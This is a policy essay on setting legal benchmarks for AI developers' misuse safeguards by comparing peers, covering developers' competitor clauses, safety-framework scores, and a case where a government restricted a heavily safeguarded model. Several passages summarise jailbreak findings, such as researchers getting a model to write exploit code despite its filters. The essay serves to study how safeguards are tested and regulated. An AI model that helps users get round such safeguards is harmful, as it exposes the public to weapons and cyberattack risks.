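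The reviewers graded against absolute standards, and the leader got only a C+. If the reviewers are roughly right, even the leading-developer benchmark would give the public only mediocre protection.

### The leading developer

The main argument for the leading-developer benchmark is that deploying a safeguard proves it is feasible, which is also the reason already given for looking at competitors at all. The benchmark also rises as soon as the leader improves, without a new rule, and nobody can lower it by adding weak companies to the peer set.

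The difference in protection can be large too. In the hypothetical industry described earlier, the leader blocks 98% of attacks and the median developer 70%. If attacks were independent, someone who tried ten would have an 18% chance of at least one success against the leader and a 97% chance against the median developer.

But A's deployment proves only that A could run the safeguard, given its own money, customers and risks. A may have adopted it to win cautious clients, or because its model is unusually dangerous. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI introduced it as its Astra model approached the company's highest threshold for cyberattack capability. The overhead may be worthwhile for Astra but wasteful for a model that can barely write an exploit.

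A's safeguard may also be unproven. When only one firm uses a method, few outsiders have had the chance to find its flaws or count the harmless requests it blocks. HSE refused, for similar reasons, to treat a few employers' high standards as compulsory until it had evaluated them.

The top score in any test is also partly luck. Suppose seven developers all have safeguards that would block 90% of attacks in the long run, but each test result has a random error with a standard deviation of three points. The best of the seven results will average about 94%. A regulator that set the requirement there would require more than any of the seven can reliably deliver. The third-best result would average about 91%, and the median 90%.

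The leader's incentives are harder to predict. A might hide a new safeguard or promote it to burden competitors, probably depending on which developer could add it for less money. A gains from a mandate if B would have to spend far more than A to add the safeguard. But if B could copy it for almost nothing, A loses a selling point and may prefer to say little about it.

Leaders are fairly open at the moment, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists setting an example and advocating for policy as ways to spread its recommendations across the industry. But no rule yet forces B to match A, so we can't tell from this openness how A would behave under one. When A lobbies for its own methods to become law, competitors will suspect its motives even if the methods are good.

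A regulator could reduce both problems by counting only safeguards that outsiders have tested and by adopting a waiting period like the Clean Air Act's, but much shorter than 18 months.

### The median

One advantage of the median is that at least half the industry already meets it, so any flaws in the safeguards have had time to become public, and several firms can clearly afford the cost. The requirement also doesn't change sharply when one company announces something new, and a single lucky test result hardly affects it. A developer can plan around it, and a court can defend it as ordinary care.

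A median benchmark would also help with the worst laggards, whose models are the ones attackers look for. In the hypothetical industry, it would raise the weakest developer from blocking 20% of attacks to 70%. That is a bigger improvement than going from 70% to 98%, at least in percentage points.

The obvious objection to a median benchmark is that the whole industry may be careless, as the tug owners were in *The T.J. Hooper*. Half the developers pass by definition, however poor their safeguards are, and a developer that knows its competitors are equally weak has little reason to spend more.

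The median could also drift downwards, depending on how the regulator applies it. Suppose every developer must meet last year's median of 70%. The median is then more likely to stagnate than to fall. Developers that comply can't pull it below 70%, but those at 98%, 96% and 91% are free to drop to that level, and if they do, the median will stay there indefinitely.

A real decline is possible where nobody is bound in advance, for example if a court looks back at what was customary. It can also happen when weak newcomers join the peer set, or when new attack methods lower every developer's score. The Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek lower grades in summer 2026 than in winter 2025, while Meta's grade rose. Some of these changes may be due to the grading method, since one reviewer and two indicators were new.

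### Requiring what several peers already do

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards suggests a rule between these two. Timm and colleagues argue that setting a minimum is much easier than working out how much protection is enough, which requires detailed modelling of attackers and risks. Under their minimum, developers should use defences already common in the industry to stop attacks that are easy to find.

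A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered attack from FAR.AI's collection can reliably get it to give usable help with weapons of mass harm or cyberattacks. The collection's techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, so a developer can't pass by preparing for a fixed list. Timm and colleagues say that if a model fails, its security is definitely not state of the art, but that a model that passes may still be insecure.

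The feasibility claim is stronger than the one behind the leading-developer benchmark. Several firms run the defences in production and have described them publicly, so one firm's unusual budget or customers can't explain their use.

The reasoning can be generalized into a rule that requires whatever at least *k* comparable developers already achieve, though FAR.AI itself says only "multiple" developers. Choosing between the leader and the median then means choosing *k*. In the hypothetical industry of seven developers, *k* = 1 gives the leader's 98%, *k* = 2 gives 96%, *k* = 3 gives 91%, and *k* = 4, a majority, gives the median of 70%.

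A top group of two or three companies seems about right. The regulator counts down from the top, so adding weak companies to the peer set does not change the benchmark. In the Future of Life Institute's index, the third-best score is 2.01 in all four peer sets, while the median ranges from 0.88 to 2.01.

The rule has some problems of its own:

- If A is far ahead of everyone else, its achievement hardly counts. With scores of 98%, 75% and 70% at the top, *k* = 2 gives a requirement of only 75%.
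- The second firm to adopt a safeguard makes it compulsory for the rest, so a firm might decline to be second.
- Several firms can adopt the same useless measure, so the regulator still has to check that it works.

The first of these is the most serious. A regulator could deal with it by treating a lone leader's safeguard as evidence rather than a requirement. B would then have to explain why it does not use the safeguard and show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The court in *The T.J. Hooper* treated one towing line's radios in a similar way.

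The rule is also easier to apply to misuse safeguards than to weight security, which outsiders cannot test.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Several developers' policies already take account of what competitors do, which gives some evidence about incentives. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks, says that if a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and show that its safeguards remain "more protective than the other AI developer".

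These conditions are weaker than they look. If attackers can already use B's unprotected model, lowering A's safeguards adds little to the overall risk, by the weakest-link argument. A can also easily stay more protective than B when B does almost nothing. In the hypothetical industry, a developer at 98% could drop to 21% and still be more protective than the one at 20%. The last condition does rule out an endless spiral, because two developers with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other.

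Under another part of the policy, OpenAI's internal safety group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the safeguards on them when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions do not apply to that decision.

The clause may not last, since Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the policy in August 2026. But OpenAI was still applying the policy in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability, and says that it therefore needs stronger safeguards. So OpenAI raised its requirements for Astra less than two months after FAR.AI found hundreds of working attacks on two competitors' models. This is only mild evidence against a race to the bottom, because Astra was also more dangerous.

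By contrast, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, has no clause about competitors in its sections on accepting and reducing risk. Under the framework, if the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has reduced the risk. The commitment that regulators can enforce is firmer in this respect than the voluntary one.

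Anthropic has changed its position more openly, by dropping its old promise to pause. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
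- If all competitors that have such models, or soon will, can make that argument, Anthropic will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay until it does.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

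"Highly capable" here means roughly that a model could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic said in November that its current models had not reached this point but future ones might soon (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*).

The second commitment is fragile because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. A single competitor that lags or keeps its safeguards secret is enough to release Anthropic from it. In the third, which applies to all models, Anthropic holds itself to something close to a leading-developer benchmark with a cost test, but sets no deadline. A company with such a policy would find it hard to object in principle when a regulator asks B to do the same.

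Some of Anthropic's promises remain unconditional. It has promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

### Pause pledges and the cost of going first

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat from its pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

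*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is a post defending Anthropic's change, which its author had pushed for. It points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. It also concedes that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The defence is reasonable, but it makes voluntary pledges look even less reliable, because it shows that Anthropic was free to drop its commitments from the start.

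These policies are good evidence that developers expect to suffer if they are more careful than their competitors, but weaker evidence that this happens. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute observed that the leading companies supported a pause only if others stopped at the same time, and that none would commit to moving first. By early December, two of them had gone some way towards moving first. Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and described this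 as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its delay. This counts slightly against the idea that investors always punish caution, but one day's trading is weak evidence and six weeks is a short delay. A better test would be a safeguard that takes a fifth more computing power for as long as the model is on sale.

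Both companies still want rules that bind their competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps, and OpenAI proposed that developers show their safeguards are adequate before passing agreed capability thresholds. The companies may want such rules because they fear being undercut, but they may also want to burden weaker competitors.

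The competitor clauses are another reason for a regulator to avoid the median. If the rule requires only 70%, B can comply and still lack safeguards comparable to those of a developer at 98%. OpenAI could then argue that its clause applies and lower its requirements, even though everyone is obeying the law. A requirement of 91% or 96% would make that argument much weaker.

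## Comparing safeguard by safeguard or developer by developer

A regulator that requires what several peers already do still has to decide what to compare. It could take the best practice for each safeguard, with the classifier requirement coming from one developer and the weight-security requirement from another, but this can produce a set of requirements that no developer meets. Or it could require every developer to match the one with the best overall protection, but this lets a developer make up for a dangerous weakness with an unrelated strength. Comparing developers on each threat, counting all their safeguards against it together, avoids most of both problems.

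### The peer ceiling

The nonprofit SaferAI has measured how much the two methods differ when applied to companies' published safety frameworks. Its study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%.

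They then combined the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion into one imaginary developer. Its score, the "peer ceiling", is 54%, which is three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic's.

Two oversight criteria show how the ceiling gets so far above every real company's score. OpenAI scores 90% for its board's safety committee but 0% for oversight by a body outside the board. Anthropic scores 25% for board oversight and 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI averages 45% and Anthropic 50%, but a hypothetical company with both OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust would average 83%.

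| Part of the framework | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling | Gap from median to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% | 55 points |
| Treatment (the safeguards and their monitoring) | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% | 33 points |
| Identification (finding the risks) | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% | 31 points |
| Analysis (setting limits and thresholds) | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% | 22 points |

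The large gap in governance may exist mostly because laggards haven't adopted established practices, such as the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and airlines have long had. The gap in analysis is small because even the best companies have little for others to copy. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. A benchmark based on peers therefore can't require much of a laggard in this area, whichever method the regulator uses.

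These scores cover written commitments, not what companies do or how well it works. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although the company had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A company could also score well for having capability thresholds and still set them too high to catch anything. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five with the most capable models. These companies may have good ideas, or they may find ambitious promises easier to make because they are less likely to have to keep them. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

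The scores are also out of date, because the study covers frameworks available in October 2025 and several companies have since revised theirs. Anthropic's score, for example, is for the policy it replaced in February 2026. The 54% is therefore decent evidence that stronger commitments existed somewhere in the industry, but weak evidence that one company could carry them all out at once.

### A different best plant for each pollutant

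American boiler owners raised much the same objection against EPA in *United States Sugar Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2016), a case about limits on toxic emissions from boilers and waste incinerators. EPA had to base these limits on the best existing units, but often no unit was best for every pollutant. A boiler could be among the cleanest for one pollutant and among the dirtiest for another. EPA therefore based its limit for soot on one unit, for example, and its limit for hydrogen chloride on another.

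For at least two kinds of boiler, no unit met all of the resulting limits. Of 28 small incinerators at remote sites, only two met every limit for existing units, and none met every limit for new ones. Industry groups argued that the statute's "best controlled" unit meant a real machine, not a "hypothetical composite" of several.

The court upheld EPA's method. The statute didn't specify how to decide which units were best, so the court asked only whether EPA's reading was reasonable. It found the reading reasonable because the statute aims at the greatest achievable reduction in emissions, which the court took to mean a reduction in each listed pollutant. The Supreme Court abandoned this kind of deference to agencies in 2024, so a similar new rule might face a harder test.

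It also found no good way to pick the best unit overall. If EPA added up each unit's emissions, the unit with the lowest total might emit very little of one pollutant and a great deal of another. Some limits would be strict and others lenient, "with no principled reason for the difference". If EPA gave more weight to the most dangerous pollutants, it would have to rank their risks without guidance from Congress, which had deliberately moved away from risk-based standards.

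An exception for conflicting controls matters a lot for AI. During the debate on the 1990 law, Senator David Durenberger said that if two control technologies can't be used together, EPA should choose the one that is better overall for health and the environment. The industry groups couldn't point to any such conflict, and EPA had found no technical reason why plants could not combine the equipment. With no conflict shown, the court did not consider the limits unlawful merely because few or no units met all of them.

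The case gives less support for comparing AI safeguards one at a time than it first seems to, because EPA set separate limits for pollutants and let plants choose their own equipment. EPA did not demand the best filter from one plant and the best scrubber from another. In AI, the nearest equivalent of a pollutant is a threat, such as help with biological weapons or theft of model weights, while a misuse classifier is more like a filter.

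### What each method gets wrong

The best argument for comparing developers safeguard by safeguard is that it stops a developer from offsetting weak biology screening with good publications, which would not stop someone trying to make a pathogen. Overall grades allow such offsetting. For example, the C+ that the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic in 2026 combines a B+ for information sharing with a D+ for existential safety.

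Comparing developers overall also depends on weights that nobody can fully justify. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it counted more than written frameworks. Both rankings are defensible, so a developer that has to match "the best company" could argue for years about which company that is. The D.C. Circuit saw the same difficulty in a case about boilers.

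The case for comparing whole developers is that safeguards can substitute for one another. A developer with an excellent classifier may reasonably train its model to refuse less often, so that biologists have fewer legitimate requests refused. If a regulator combined the strictest refusal training from one company with the strictest classifier from another, it would be requiring more than either company thought necessary.

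Extra layers also use computing power and block some harmless requests. If three layers each block 2% of harmless requests and their mistakes are independent, together they block about 6%. EPA had evidence that plants could combine their equipment, but nobody has shown that the best safeguards from every AI developer can be combined. Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear whether a practice that works for one company would transfer to another. A real developer at least shows that its own combination works in a product people will use.

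The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether developers can combine the best practices without unacceptable drawbacks. They probably can combine internal audits with board committees. Strict refusal training and a strict classifier are technically compatible, but using both may make a model less useful to legitimate users.

### An example with three developers

Suppose developers X, Y and Z each have three safeguards: refusal training, a misuse classifier and weight security. The first two both protect against biological misuse, and the classifier checks only the attacks that get past refusal training. An auditor scores weight security by the share of controls on a published list that the developer has in place.

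| | X | Y | Z | Best on each safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that refusal training stops | 60% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Remaining attacks that the classifier stops | 95% | 90% | 60% | 95% |
| Weight-security controls in place | 85% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Average of the three scores | 80% | 85% | 80% | 92% |
| Attacks that the first two stop together | 98% | 98.5% | 96% | 99.5% |

If the regulator uses the leader as its benchmark, Y fails all three tests when the regulator compares each safeguard separately, but passes when it compares developers by their average, because Y is then the leader.

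Comparing developers by threat gives a more sensible answer than comparing them safeguard by safeguard or by overall average. By threat, Y passes on biological misuse and fails on weight theft. Its two layers against biological misuse let through 15 attacks in 1,000, compared with 20 for X and 40 for Z, so it seems wrong to call Y a laggard there. But Y has the worst weight security of the three, which its high average hides.

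The regulator might still want Y to copy X's classifier and Z's refusal training, which would cut the 15 successful attacks to 5. But suppose each of those safeguards blocks 5% of harmless biology questions, while each of Y's own blocks 2%. If the mistakes are independent, Y would go from blocking about 4% of harmless questions to about 10%. That could be worth it for a model that can give real help with a weapon, but the regulator would have to justify it by weighing the reduced risk against the extra blocked questions, because no competitor already uses both safeguards.

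### Bundles and equivalent protection

A bundle here means all the safeguards a developer uses against one threat. The regulator sets a requirement for each bundle and doesn't allow a surplus in one to cover a shortfall in another. Within a bundle, the developer can choose its own mix if it proves the mix protects at least as well as its peers' safeguards.

The EU Code already has two rough bundles of safeguards, because it treats safety mitigations and cybersecurity as separate duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary. Misuse safeguards probably need to be split further, at least between biology and cyber, because a good biology classifier won't stop someone from writing malware.

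SaferAI's scores suggest that bundles of this size wouldn't weaken the benchmark much. For security measures against theft, the peer ceiling is 74%, and one company, Amazon, reaches it. For safeguards against misuse, the ceiling is 40%, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reach. Across whole frameworks, however, the best real company scores 20 points below the imaginary one.

No company leads on both theft and misuse. Amazon scores only 25% on misuse, and none of the three leaders on misuse scores above 40% on theft. If the regulator required the second-best score in each bundle, 49% on theft and 40% on misuse, every company would still fail at least one requirement. If it required the third-best score, 40% on both, Anthropic and OpenAI would pass. This is another reason to require what three peers do, though the scores are for documents and the result might not hold for the safeguards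 themselves.

The developer should prove equivalence, as it does under HSE's guidance on good practice. Stelling and colleagues similarly let a company get full marks on some criteria by a different route, for example by having outsiders carry out evaluations that it doesn't do well itself.

The proof needed for a bundle of safeguards depends on how they work together. An attacker who wants help with a weapon has to get past every layer, so a strong classifier can make up for weak refusal training. But the layers are rarely independent, because a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the classifier. Testers should therefore attack the whole system, as FAR.AI did, rather than multiply the scores of its parts.

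Weight security is different because a thief needs only one way in, so a developer should have to show that each alternative control protects the same route at least as well as the one it replaces.

A developer that relies on a single very strong layer may match its peers in today's tests, then lose nearly all its protection when someone finds a way around that layer. Testers should therefore also try the system with one layer switched off at a time, much as SecureBio tested a version of OpenAI's model without its biological classifiers. A developer whose protection collapses in that test is not equivalent to a peer with several working layers, even if their overall scores are the same.

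The number of bundles should stay small, because each extra one makes a good developer more likely to fail by chance. Suppose seven developers protect their models equally well, so only random error determines how their scores rank. Each developer has a three in seven chance of reaching the third-best score in one bundle, but only about a 1.4% chance of doing so in all of five independent bundles. An AI regulator would therefore need a statistical margin for error, like the one EPA adds because it usually judges a unit's emissions from three short test runs.

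The regulator must also decide whether a developer can average across its models. EPA let sites average emissions across their boilers, but refused this for incinerators because the law treated each incinerator separately. The incinerator rule suits AI better, because an attacker can choose the developer's weakest model.

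## Matching the duty to how capable the model is

So far, Developer B has had weaker safeguards than Developer A but a model of about the same ability. Many developers with weaker safeguards also have less capable models. It would be wasteful to make a developer protect a model that can barely explain a laboratory protocol as heavily as one that might help build a weapon, though a model less capable than the leader's can still be dangerous.

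One rule, "same capability, same safeguards", deals with both kinds of lag. It relies on capability thresholds, which METR describes as points where a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new protections. When B's model reaches a threshold, B must provide protection at least as good as the leader had when the leader's model reached it. B doesn't need extra safeguards for thresholds its model hasn't reached, including any the leader has since added for more dangerous abilities. For example, a developer whose model is far less skilled at cyberattacks than OpenAI's Astra would not have to copy Astra's extra safeguards.

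### The rule with dates

Anthropic first activated its stronger biology safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so with ChatGPT Agent in July. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. If B's model matched Opus 4 after the average lag, B's duty would begin in December 2025. It would begin in September 2025 with the shortest lag and in July 2026 with the longest.

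The delay makes the leader's practice a fairer benchmark. By December 2025 Google DeepMind had also added stronger protections, so B could not complain that one unusually cautious firm had set the requirement. Outsiders had had months to attack the leaders' safeguards, and B had known since May roughly what safeguards it would need. The delay therefore serves much the same purpose as the Clean Air Act's waiting period, though less well as followers catch up.

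Someone still has to decide when B has crossed the threshold. B's own tests are the obvious evidence, but a developer that tests carelessly will find less danger. A regulator could instead presume that B has crossed the threshold once its model matches Opus 4 on a general measure of capability, and let B rebut this with good tests of the dangerous ability. This approach is fairer the more closely general scores track dangerous ability.

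### How far behind the followers are

Most recent estimates put followers between two and ten months behind. Many of them compare open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an average lag of four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. This estimate uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. *The Epoch Brief* puts the gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag for cyber capabilities alone.

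Other estimates of the lag use different tests and reach different results. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* relies on Artificial Analysis' general index. IAPS's *After Mythos* estimates the lag for China's AI ecosystem as a whole.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
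|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Open-weight and closed models, general index | About 2 to 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
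| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| IAPS | China's AI ecosystem and the American frontier | 7 to 8 months |

The lag on private benchmarks is nearly twice the lag on public ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, because developers cannot tune a model to questions they haven't seen. If the true lag is nine months but public benchmarks show five, a regulator relying on the public ones would start B's duty four months too early. Starting too early is safer than starting too late, but B could fairly complain.

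A general score can also understate the danger of a model, because a developer might train it heavily in biology and leave it mediocre at everything else. The choice of tests is open to argument too. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, its own results put the model ahead of Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks. Moonshot could cite those 12 when selling the model, and the other 23 when arguing to a regulator that it lags the frontier.

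### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

Even a perfect benchmark score would not show whether the model helps anyone do something dangerous. The best public evidence on this is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without misuse classifiers.

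The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to be meaningful. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

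So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The team therefore pooled the results across tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an upper limit of 2.35. If 1,000 similar novices tried the core sequence, about 66 would succeed without AI and about 87 with it, or 155 at the upper limit.

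The trial is especially relevant to the rule because the models included the Opus 4 series, with which Anthropic had just activated its biology safeguards. The models gave novices, at least, very little of the help that those safeguards were a precaution against. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected AI to raise completion from 12% to 27%. A weaker model would probably help similar people with similar tools even less.

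The trial's participants were beginners, whereas a trained biologist can spot a model's mistakes and ask better follow-up questions. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences, a weakness that newer specialised systems have reduced. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial supports giving B a chance to show that its model is less useful than its scores suggest, but not exempting every model at the mid-2025 level.

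### The added-risk argument

The main argument for requiring less strict safeguards on a weaker model is that the model adds little risk when attackers can already use a stronger one. Added risk is the difference between the danger with B's model on the market and the danger without it.

Suppose an attacker has $1,000 to spend on getting past safeguards. A's model could help with 90% of the steps in a harmful project, but its safeguards cost more than $14,000 to break. B's model could help with 70%, and its safeguards cost $100 to break. A model that anyone can download for free could help with 60%. The attacker can't afford to break A's safeguards, so B's model adds 10 percentage points to what the free model offers. If B's safeguards cost $5,000 to break, this attacker would be back at 60%. If B's model could help with only 55% of the steps, it would add nothing, however weak its safeguards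 were.

The argument therefore works only when another model is at least as useful to the attacker and at least as easy to misuse. B can't cite A's stronger model, because A's safeguards stop this attacker from misusing it.

The argument also fails when several developers use it at once. If a fourth developer sells an unprotected model just like B's, it and B can each truthfully say that their own model adds nothing, although together the two models add the same 10 points. A regulator can avoid this by excluding from the comparison any model whose developer also owes better safeguards. It should count only models it can do nothing about, such as those whose weights are already public.

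A second argument is that society has time to adapt before the followers arrive. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage before the same abilities spread widely among attackers. If defenders use the strongest models to find and fix software flaws, fewer will remain for a follower's model to find seven months later. The follower's safeguards would then matter somewhat less than the leader's did.

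This is more convincing for software than for biology, where seven months is probably too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine. Even in software, fixes can help attackers exploit flaws that defenders found first. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model behind the frontier, had turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates. This cost roughly $1,000 per release.

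### Why a follower may owe more than the leader did

Attackers have also had time to improve. B should therefore have to match the protection the leader had at the threshold, measured against current attacks, so an exact copy of Anthropic's May 2025 classifier might not be enough. B should also be free to use a newer method that blocks fewer harmless requests, since the first version of a safeguard is often crude.

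Tools can make an old model more dangerous without any change to the model itself. Hong and colleagues mention easier interfaces and links to software that automates laboratory work as things their trial did not measure. A model that was below a threshold on release could cross it a year later because someone built a better tool around it. A regulator would need to test models with the best tools available to the public, and repeat the tests while the model is on sale. (A closed developer can add safeguards when that happens. An open-weight developer can't add them to copies that people have already downloaded.)

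By the weakest-link argument, A's classifier also loses much of its value if B releases an equally capable model without one, and by then A may have spent months turning away legitimate biologists. These are good reasons not to give B a lighter duty merely because B arrived late. A lighter duty makes sense only if B can show that defenders have reduced the danger in the meantime.

### The Claude Fable 5 restriction

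In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, which probably had the strongest safeguards of any model on the market. Anthropic had released it for general use on June 9, alongside Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model but had fewer safeguards, and it went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. In *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Understanding AI judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

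On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on June 12, Anthropic objected that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

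Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested them, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Among them were Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8. All eight models Anthropic listed could also reproduce the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

This claim is specific enough for others to check, and the models include one from a direct competitor and another from a Chinese company. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, and no independent replication seems to be public. Government testers did examine Fable 5's safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong, but that finding doesn't show what weaker models can do. The lifting of the controls doesn't confirm the claim either, because by then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than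 99% of the time.

If Anthropic is right, the restriction fits badly with "same capability, same safeguards". Either the disputed help was dangerous and every developer whose model could give it had a duty to add a similar filter, or it was routine and a poor reason to suspend Fable 5. The repair also looks odd, because when the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could reproduce the exploit. On Anthropic's own account, the repair therefore did almost nothing to limit attackers, while the classifier interrupts more ordinary coding work.

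The government had a better argument, whether or not it relied on it. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. A small hole in those safeguards is more worrying than the same hole in Haiku 4.5's, because a larger one might expose much more capability. That justifies faster investigation and stricter testing of the most capable models, but it is a weaker reason to suspend a product over what one narrow technique had exposed so far.

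Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks partly by "capability gain", meaning how far they take the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar severity scale in November. This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but as a legal test it would have the flaw already described, because each poorly protected model on the market would lower the scores of jailbreaks of other developers' models.

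### Compute, tests or hazard levels

The rule also needs a threshold that outsiders can apply. The simplest kind is based on the amount of computation used in training. A Senate bill described in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California's SB 53. A House bill from July 2026 sets its threshold at $100 million worth of computing power and adds a revenue test, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* from Ted Lieu's office.

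Developers know how much computation and money a model will take before they finish training it, and these numbers are hard to dispute. But as methods improve, a follower can match Opus 4's ability with less computation than Anthropic used, and so build an equally dangerous model that stays under the threshold. A fixed dollar threshold also loosens over time, when a regulator would want it to tighten, because $100 million buys more computation each year.

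Thresholds based on tests follow the danger more closely. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further protection. But each developer picks its own levels and runs most of the tests itself, so two developers with equally dangerous models can reach different conclusions about whether their models have crossed a threshold.

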